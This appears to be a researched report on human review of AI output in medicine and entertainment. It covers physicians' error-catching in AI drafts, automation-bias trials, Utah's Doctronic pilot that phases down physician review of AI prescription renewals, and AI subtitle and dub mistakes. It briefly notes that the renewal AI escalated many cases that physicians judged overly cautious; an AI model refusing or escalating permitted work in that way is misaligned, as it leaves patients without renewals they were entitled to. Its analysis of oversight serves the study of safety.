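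Clinicians also bring local knowledge, such as which tests a rural clinic can run and whether a patient can afford the journey to a hospital. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a study from Kenya, found that models' answers to written cases were more accurate and safer than clinicians'. The clinicians reliably earned high ratings only for relevance to the local setting and for avoiding demographic and socio-economic bias. The LLM judges in Rwanda could not assess this kind of bias.

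Experts and patients also have to decide together how much each criterion matters. More warnings about urgent symptoms help some patients get treatment in time but send others to hospital unnecessarily, and medical knowledge alone can't settle how to weigh these effects. In the dizziness example, if the warning were worth 5 points instead of 10, the short, safe reply would win. Its score would rise from 0.32 to 0.40, while the score of the reply with the dangerous advice would drop from 0.40 to 0.25.

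## Physicians looking for errors in AI advice and drafts

Even a model that scores well on physicians' criteria makes mistakes, and hospitals generally rely on a clinician to find them before a reply reaches a patient or a note enters the medical record. In several experiments, clinicians missed more errors than they caught. Reviewers did much better in an older study of dictated notes, and the reasons for the difference suggest how hospitals could improve their review.

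### How a draft becomes a reply or a note

When a patient writes to a clinic through its website or app, the software can show the clinician an AI draft reply beside the message. The clinician either edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI drafts consultation notes. A microphone records the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician reviews and approves.

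Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafted replies in one live pilot and 17.5% in another, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. In the second pilot, they used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. Use later rose to 35.8%, perhaps because 17 nurses had joined. Nurses in the first pilot were also more likely than physicians to recommend the tool.

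The drafts haven't clearly saved time either. The same review describes a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer answers. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

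AI-drafted notes seem to help more. Most studies in O'Kane and colleagues' review found that clinicians spent less time writing notes, although few of the studies had a control group. In the largest survey, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. Clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Replaying a 15-minute consultation would take more than three times as long, so clinicians who want to keep the time savings have to check the note largely from memory.

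Frequent editing doesn't prove that clinicians catch errors. A clinician can rewrite the greeting in the reply to the dizzy patient and leave the wrong dose in place. In the examples from the Tai-Seale trial, physicians kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. This is encouraging, but nobody knew how many errors the drafts had contained.

### Errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians answer patient messages using AI drafts, some of which contained planted errors, including wrong facts and harmful omissions. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports in its summary that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal properly with the errors. Together, these figures imply that only about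 20 physicians took part, so the true catch rate could easily be well above or below one-third.

The consequences depend on how many drafts are dangerous and how many clinicians use. In a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to the systematic review. Suppose a clinic has drafts of that quality and physicians who miss two-thirds of the dangerous ones:

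dangerous replies if physicians use every draft: 7% × 2/3 ≈ 4.7%

dangerous replies if physicians use one draft in five: 7% × 2/3 × 1/5 ≈ 0.9%

The second figure assumes that physicians are as likely to use a dangerous draft as a safe one. That is probably too pessimistic, since clinicians may reject drafts that look wrong. GPT-4 is also an old model, so neither figure describes a current system. But the calculation shows that low use of drafts has probably protected patients. If drafts improve enough that clinicians use most of them, the number of dangerous replies could rise even though each draft is safer.

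### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

Physicians also ask language models for advice on diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2026 trial in *NEJM AI*, tested what happens when this advice is wrong. The 44 physicians in the trial worked in Pakistan and had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's advice alongside ordinary medical resources.

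Half the physicians received the model's unaltered advice. The other half received advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to marked the answers:

| | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three cases | Difference after statistical adjustment |
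|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Cases with the right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion because they include three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians with wrong advice gave the right leading diagnosis in this share of the other three:

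2 × 76.1% − 90.5% = 61.7%

So physicians overcame the wrong advice, or never read it, in roughly three out of five cases, far more often than they caught errors in drafted replies to patients. A physician making a diagnosis has to think through the case anyway, whereas a busy physician can send a finished reply with a click.

The trial shows that automation bias remains a large problem after 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training reduced that bias, because every participant was trained, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The physician Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nevertheless reads the trial as showing that training made no difference.

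Medical experience seems to help, but only when reviewers have a lot of it. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced ones. But *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the moderately experienced group gave the correct rating only 24.8% of the time when the supposed AI was wrong, five percentage points more than the inexperienced group. A hospital that replaces its most junior reviewers with slightly more senior ones may therefore gain little.

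Junior clinicians did even worse in a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They looked for invented content in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. Ashoo reports that they detected only 15.8% of the invented content, and that 13% of the clinicians detected none.

The clinicians also did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher, which matters for any policy that relies on people to check dangerous outputs more carefully. One likely reason is that greater effort doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. Another is that nothing about a plausible false statement shows that it needs checking, whatever the topic. However, the patients were imaginary, so the clinicians may not have felt the difference in stakes as they would at work.

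### Why review worked for dictated notes

O'Kane and colleagues cite a much better result, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in computer-generated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) and are the shares of notes with at least one significant error. Physicians at two US health systems dictated the notes in 2016, and speech recognition software, not a language model, transcribed them.

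Two people then reviewed each note. A professional medical transcriptionist edited it, and the physician who had dictated it read and signed it. Zhou and colleagues made their own careful transcripts of the recordings for 217 notes and compared them with each version:

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
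| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. These are net reductions, since a reviewer can also add errors, but they are close to catch rates. The physicians' figure is the fairer comparison with AI drafts, which usually only a clinician reviews. It is still higher than the one-third in the study by Biro and colleagues, perhaps because the physicians were checking their own words.

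Transcriptionists had several advantages. Editing was their whole job, and they normally work with the recording, so they don't have to remember what the physician said. They also expected mistakes, because the software got about 7% of words wrong. Many of its errors were obvious. In one note, it turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated".

Other errors were easy to overlook. The software wrote "verapamil", a heart drug, when the physician had said "Rapamune", a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted kidneys. A language model's errors are more often easy to overlook, because its drafts read fluently even when they are wrong.

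The comparison suggests that a hospital can get good results from review if the reviewer has time, the original recording and a reason to expect errors. A physician approving AI drafts between appointments may have none of these. Dictation also has one right answer, what the physician said, and a transcriptionist can check it without deciding what the patient needs.

### What the draft leaves out

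One error in the dictation study survived both reviews. A physician had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "as needed" for pain, and the signed note left out "as needed". Nothing in the remaining sentence looks wrong, so a reader has no reason to question it.

Omissions like this are a bigger problem in AI-drafted notes than invented content is. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 AI-drafted notes against transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors examined every sentence of each note and transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when nobody corrected it:

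| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Errors classed as major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

An invented sentence was more likely to be dangerous than an omitted one, but omissions were so much more common that they caused over three times as many major errors. The two percentages in the first row have different denominators, so the counts per 100 notes are easier to compare.

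Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software. The averages include several unsuccessful designs. In one, a model first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the resulting 25 notes contained 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions. The team reduced errors by revising the model's instructions, for example by telling it to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of fever. With 25 notes per version, major inventions fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten, or two for every five notes.

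A clinician has to doubt a sentence in the draft to notice an invention, but has to remember what was said in the consultation to notice an omission. If the dizzy patient also mentioned recently starting sleeping pills and the draft note recorded only the new tablet, every sentence in the note would be accurate, and a clinician who had forgotten the remark would approve it. Each consultation in the study had about 110 transcript sentences, far too many to compare with every note in routine practice.

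Asgari and colleagues cite research that found an average of at least one error and four omissions per note in notes written by people. A hospital deciding whether to use AI notes should therefore compare signed AI notes with signed human ones. Even if physicians catch few of the errors in AI drafts, that alone doesn't show which notes are better.

### How far the experiments apply to real clinics

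Most of the evidence on how often physicians catch AI errors comes from simulations with invented patients. At work, a physician who knows the patient or remembers the consultation may notice that a draft doesn't fit, but interruptions and long days may make errors easier to miss. It's therefore hard to say whether real catch rates are higher or lower than in simulations.

The diagnosis trial also put errors into half the cases, whereas real systems are usually right far more often. Physicians then have fewer wrong suggestions to follow, which reduces the harm from automation bias, but the remaining errors are probably harder to catch because reviewers stop expecting them. Current models are much better than GPT-4o, and no one has shown whether clinicians catch a larger or smaller share of the errors these models make.

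Care can improve even when physicians catch few of an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with almost 106,000 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their screen-reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The AI in that trial analyses images instead of generating text. Still, comparing the trial with the mammogram experiment suggests that women can benefit overall if the AI's suggestions are good enough, even though radiologists may well follow the wrong ones.

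The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't be used to answer this question. Physicians who received wrong advice in half their cases did worse than those who received only correct advice, but some might have done even worse without AI.

Short trials also miss what happens after months of reliance on AI. According to the same review, physicians in one study who were working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than a loss of skill may explain the drop. But a loss of skill would be a serious problem for a safeguard that depends on the physician's independent judgement.

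When physicians make few corrections in a live system, the drafts may be good or the review may be poor. Knowing which matters most where officials plan to reduce physician review in steps, as Utah does for AI prescription renewals. If reviewers catch only a small share of errors, each error prevented also costs more.

### Who gives an opinion first

Asking physicians to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's might reduce its sway over them. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer, with 70 US physicians. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, compare its view with the physician's and comment on where the two disagreed. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases.

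The physicians who answered first scored 75% using conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9% higher than those who saw it second.

This doesn't show that the AI should go first when it may be wrong, because the researchers planted no errors and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. A design that makes people follow the AI more closely will tend to raise their scores under these conditions, but could lower them when the advice is faulty.

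Having physicians answer first also shows how the AI's advice changes their decisions, because it records what they would have decided alone. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital could use a record of such changes to find the kinds of cases in which AI advice does harm.

The order also affected the AI's output, which included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the physician went first, but in only 3% when the AI did. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case independently, but the physician's answers were already in the conversation. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is unlikely to correct them. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's analysis before the model receives the physician's answer, and showing it only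 after the physician has submitted that answer.

### Warnings, explanations and missing facts

Reviewers would also do better if they knew which outputs to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the six cases came with wrong advice. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each piece of advice. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

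Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to large. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped.

The bigger uncertainty is whether the warnings would work on errors that models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may spot these easily. But when a model makes its own mistake, models with similar training may make it too, as the LLM judges in Rwanda shared a tendency to miss demographic bias. A green light on a wrong answer could then make physicians less careful than they would be with no light.

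Explanations can help physicians judge AI advice, depending on the format. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with AI advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a list contains less reasoning to check.

But reviewers need enough knowledge to find the faulty step. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Detailed explanations therefore suit an experienced radiologist better than a student. Ashoo adds that a model's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so a physician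 can approve reasoning that looks sound but had little to do with the conclusion.

None of these designs directly addresses omissions. O'Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of likely omissions among possible future features of note-taking software. The software could show a few transcript sentences that seem medically relevant but are missing from the draft. For the dizzy patient, the remark about sleeping pills would appear beside the note, and the clinician would only have to decide whether to include it. The flagging would have to be selective, because a clinician who sees 30 irrelevant sentences after every consultation will soon stop reading them.

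## Utah's plan to reduce physician review of AI prescription renewals in steps

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system run by Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. At first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Under the plan, physicians will later review renewals only after they reach the pharmacy, and eventually review only a sample of them. The plan therefore depends on whether the early reviews can show that the AI is safe enough to need less review.

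There is a reasonable case for trying this. All but five Utah counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients who can't get a renewal in time may go without a medicine they need. An AI renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), while the proposal lists a video visit with a Doctronic physician at $39. A $4 fee can't pay for much of a physician's time, so the low price probably depends on reducing the review.

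### What the AI may renew

The agreement was signed in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. During that time, Utah suspends some of its licensing rules so that Doctronic can test the system.

The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video. The roughly 190 permitted medicines range from vitamin D and melatonin to antidepressants, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The company left out all injectable drugs as a precaution.

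A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this information with records from Surescripts, a prescription database. The AI then asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about any side effects, allergies, other medicines or new illnesses. It also asks whether the patient has had any blood tests the medicine requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal.

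Under the agreement, the AI must pass a case to a physician licensed in Utah when:

- the database contains a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule;
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is medically complex;
- pieces of information conflict;
- the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing harm;
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician.

The patient with the dizziness would probably meet the fourth condition, provided that they mentioned it.

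### Three phases of review

Part 3C of Schedule B, the section of the agreement that contains Doctronic's safety plan, sets out how review declines:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every AI decision | Before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every AI decision | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

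News accounts of the plan differ from the signed agreement. Nonalgorithmic and Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) count the first 250 separately for each group of medicines. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicines, so this would bring the total to 2,250 or more. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, so some of these accounts may reflect later changes, but the signed text supports the table above.

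Physicians read the same amount per patient in phases one and two, but their review protects patients much less in phase two, because a patient may already have collected the tablets when a physician notices the mistake. A quick phone call might still prevent harm from a medicine that acts slowly, but it would come too late for someone who has already taken two drugs that are dangerous together.

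The agreement lists several measures of progress, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but doesn't set the scores the AI needs to reach the next phase. In practice, 250 patients seems to be a minimum. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it started, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to full automation soon.

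### Ninety-one per cent or ninety-seven

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

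For every 100 cases, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician questioned six or seven of them, and the second physician accepted about four of those, leaving about two that neither had accepted. The AI did not approve the other 28 cases. Physicians who reviewed its clinical escalations considered 69% appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the disagreements, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If Doctronic had settled those cases by coin toss instead, agreement would still have risen from 91% to about 95.5%.

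Suppose that a second physician had read all the recommendations and had also accepted 91% of them. If at least one physician accepted 97%, the share that both accepted would be:

91% + 91% − 97% = 85%

The approval rate for the same set of renewals would then be 97% if one physician's approval is enough, or 85% if both must approve. The two physicians would have agreed on 88% of the renewals, with a kappa of only about 0.27. These figures are hypothetical, but Doctronic could measure the real ones by also sending the second physician a random sample of the accepted cases, without revealing the first physician's verdict.

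A request for more information doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, and some of the first physicians may have been too cautious. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were judging a decision the AI had already made, which can lead to automation bias. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

### Thirteen safety flags

Nonalgorithmic also cites newer data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. From January to September, Doctronic received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. This could be consistent with the earlier 72%, because some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that isn't on the list before the AI could make a recommendation. Either way, the pilot has produced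 much less evidence than you would expect from the number of requests.

Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed 600 renewals, the rate was 2.2%, though with so few flags the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 1.2% to 3.7%. If they reviewed fewer, the rate was higher. With about 430 reviews it would be 3%, which matches the disagreement rate implied by the company's claim of 97% agreement, so the flags and that claim may largely describe the same kind of cases.

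The seriousness of the disagreements matters more than their percentage. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic has also said publicly that there were no adverse events.

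The absence of reported harm is good news for the patients, but it is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone, because a physician can stop a bad renewal in phase one. Harm could also go unreported. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) notes that the service doesn't alert a patient's own doctor to a refill, so a doctor who later treats the patient for a complication may not know that an AI renewed the medicine.

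### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review n cases and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare problem. If a share p of all cases contains a serious error, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the error rate for which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

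(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three. With 250 clean cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of finding at least one error if 1 in 1,000 cases is wrong | Chance if 1 in 10,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
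| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost 100% | 95% |

The first row shows what phase two would establish if physicians sampled 10% of 1,000 cases, as Fierce Healthcare describes. They would learn less from those 100 cases than from the 250 in phase one.

A limit of 1.2% may be good enough for vitamin D, where a wrong renewal rarely does much harm, but it is far too high for a blood thinner, where a serious error in one of every 83 renewals could cause many avoidable bleeds or strokes. To rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000, physicians would need to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error. At the pilot's pace of fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, that would take more than 37 years.

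The overall figure can also hide a lack of evidence about the riskiest medicines. If 20 of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and none of their renewals contained a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate for blood thinners alone would be about 14%. This is a good reason to count the first 250 cases separately for each group of medicines, as some news accounts assume the state does. Physicians could also keep reviewing every blood-thinner renewal for longer and move vitamins to sampling early.

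All these limits assume that reviewers recognise every serious error they see. If they notice only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted replies, the limit for 250 cases triples to 3.6%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the AI has misunderstood something about a patient, it may make the same mistake each time, so three renewals for one patient provide less evidence than renewals for three different patients.

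Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. That would make the service more useful, but the additional approvals would come from cases the AI used to escalate, and the earlier reviews include no AI approvals of such cases. After such a change, physicians should go back to reviewing these renewals before they are issued, even if the rest of the system stays in a later phase.

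### What monthly sampling can do

In phase three, sampling mainly serves to alert the state to problems. Suppose the service grows to 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them contain a serious error. Physicians who read a random 10% have a 65% chance of seeing at least one of these errors in a given month and a 96% chance within three months, so the state would probably learn of the problem before long. But on average, nine of the ten errors each month would reach patients without a physician reading them, and physicians would find the tenth only after the renewal had gone out.

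At the pilot's present size, a tenth of the completed renewals is fewer than seven a month, so physicians checking that sample would notice only very common errors. It makes more sense to base the move to sampling on the number of cases than on the calendar, and to have physicians keep reviewing every renewal while the total is this small.

Doctronic plans to have a language model review every interaction, and physicians could read the cases it marks as suspicious. They would still need to read a random sample, because the model may miss the same errors as the AI that made the decision, and they can't estimate the overall error rate from suspicious cases alone.

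Doctronic can collect evidence faster by testing the AI on invented patients. Physicians could write thousands of cases in which a renewal would be dangerous and count how many the AI escalates. The state has already received a report from outside testers who tried to make the system fail. According to the status page, the testers found potential weaknesses to deliberate misuse, and the state concluded that its safeguards substantially limit the likely harm to ordinary users. But tests on invented patients can't show which facts real patients forget to mention.

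### Facts the system doesn't have

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues write in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. They note that public materials don't show that the AI can read a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes. Some of the permitted medicines, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use.

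Under the agreement, the AI asks whether the patient has had the necessary tests. A patient can truthfully say yes without knowing that the result was bad. For instance, sacubitril-valsartan can raise potassium to a dangerous level without causing symptoms. If the patient feels well and the pharmacy database shows the usual dose, nothing triggers an escalation. The AI would then follow its rules and renew a medicine that a physician who had seen the test result would have stopped.

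More review in phase one wouldn't solve this, even if 30,000 cases passed without a detected error. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so they would miss the potassium result too. The AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and it would count towards the 97%.

The state could find out how often this happens by obtaining full medical records for a few hundred consenting patients and having physicians decide on their renewals with and without the records. If the decisions rarely differ, the criticism is much weaker. If they often differ for a particular medicine, the AI should have access to the relevant test result or stop renewing that medicine.

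In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's electronic health record. It weighed the advantages of access against the information that US clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair, because a busy clinic may also renew a prescription without speaking to the patient or looking at recent tests. Doctronic's questioning may even be more thorough than such a renewal. However, the patient's usual clinic can look up its own test results when something seems wrong.

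### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that every refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without it patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

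The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision, so the service was already operating at the normal standard of care. The department also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI assesses side effects, interactions and effectiveness at every renewal, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

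This is a good answer for phase one, but it won't apply once phase two begins. By then the state will need evidence that the AI's own assessment is good enough, and the reviews so far provide only part of that evidence. The board's argument also has a gap, because physicians don't always reassess as carefully as it describes. Neither side has data comparing AI renewals with ordinary ones. According to the status page, the state also lacked robust evidence of the pilot's benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

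The director of the state's AI office told Fierce Healthcare that the two sides have since set up a joint working group. The state has also responded to criticism about the lack of independent checks. A commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, summarised in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, had found no plans for an independent evaluation. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's data for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on further outside evaluation in October. Volunteers have less reason than the company's physicians to agree with the AI, but they will still need information beyond what the AI collected to find the errors that the first reviewers could not.

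The agreement also changes who answers for a mistake. Each renewal carries a physician's name, but the state won't discipline that physician just for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI authorised. This is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it also gives physicians less personal reason to insist on careful review. Injured patients keep their right to seek compensation from Doctronic, but Nonalgorithmic reports that the company's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration instead of court.

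### The same approach in other pilots

Utah has used a similar plan for psychiatric medicines in a pilot with the company Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians also start by reviewing the first 250 requests. The AI may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These triggers are more specific than "clinical complexity" in the Doctronic agreement, so testers can check them one by one. But a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from the chatbot won't activate that trigger, and 250 requests would probably include very few such patients.

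In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Doctors must review every one of these cases, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). A first prescription needs a diagnosis and a choice of treatment that no earlier prescriber has made.

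## Light review in entertainment: subtitles, dubbing and character chatbots

Entertainment is the usual example of an industry where light review is enough, and it is enough for most mistakes in subtitles, dubbing and recaps. A bad subtitle annoys viewers, and the streaming service can replace it the same day. Few people would want an expert to review every line of a cartoon's subtitles, as doctors in Utah must review every AI prescription for acne. Light review is much harder to justify for character chatbots, which are also sold as entertainment, because several families have blamed them for the deaths of their children.

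### Mistakes that viewers found first

Crunchyroll, a streaming service for anime (Japanese animation), released the first episode of *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show* with German subtitles in which one line began "ChatGPT said". A user of the social network Bluesky pointed this out on 1 July 2025, according to Engadget's *Crunchyroll blames third-party vendor for AI subtitle mess*. Anime News Network found that the words were gone by the next day. The English subtitles were also poor, with one line reading "Is gameorver. if you fall, you are out", according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Subtitle Disaster Hits Crunchyroll, AI-Powered Anime Translation Goes Hilariously Wrong*.

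Crunchyroll said an outside vendor had used AI in breach of their agreement, but didn't explain in its statement who, if anyone, had checked the subtitles. The German line appears 19 minutes into the episode, so a German speaker who watched it once would probably have caught the line, and a text search for "ChatGPT" would have found it in seconds. Like looking up a court decision, this check takes so little effort that it makes sense even when little is at stake.

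Amazon's mistake was harder to fix with a quick search. In late November 2025, viewers noticed that Prime Video offered "AI beta" dubs of several anime titles. Hodgkins's *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* lists English and Latin American Spanish versions of *Banana Fish*, *No Game, No Life Zero* and *Pet*. According to Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule*, the English voices had no emotion or convincing intonation in dramatic scenes. Complaints were spreading by Saturday 29 November, and Aftermath reports that Amazon had quietly removed the feature by Monday morning.

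Amazon didn't answer Aftermath's questions in time for publication, so it is unclear whether anyone listened to the dubs before release. Kadokawa, a rights holder for *No Game, No Life Zero*, and its partner Sentai Filmworks were obvious reviewers for that film's dub, but Popverse reports that Kadokawa had not approved an AI dub "in any form" and that Sentai had not known about the dub in advance. Amazon may not have given up on AI dubs, as a headline on GamesRadar+'s *After widespread criticism for the use of AI voice actors* mentions a later job listing connected with AI anime dubs, which Amazon deleted after five days.

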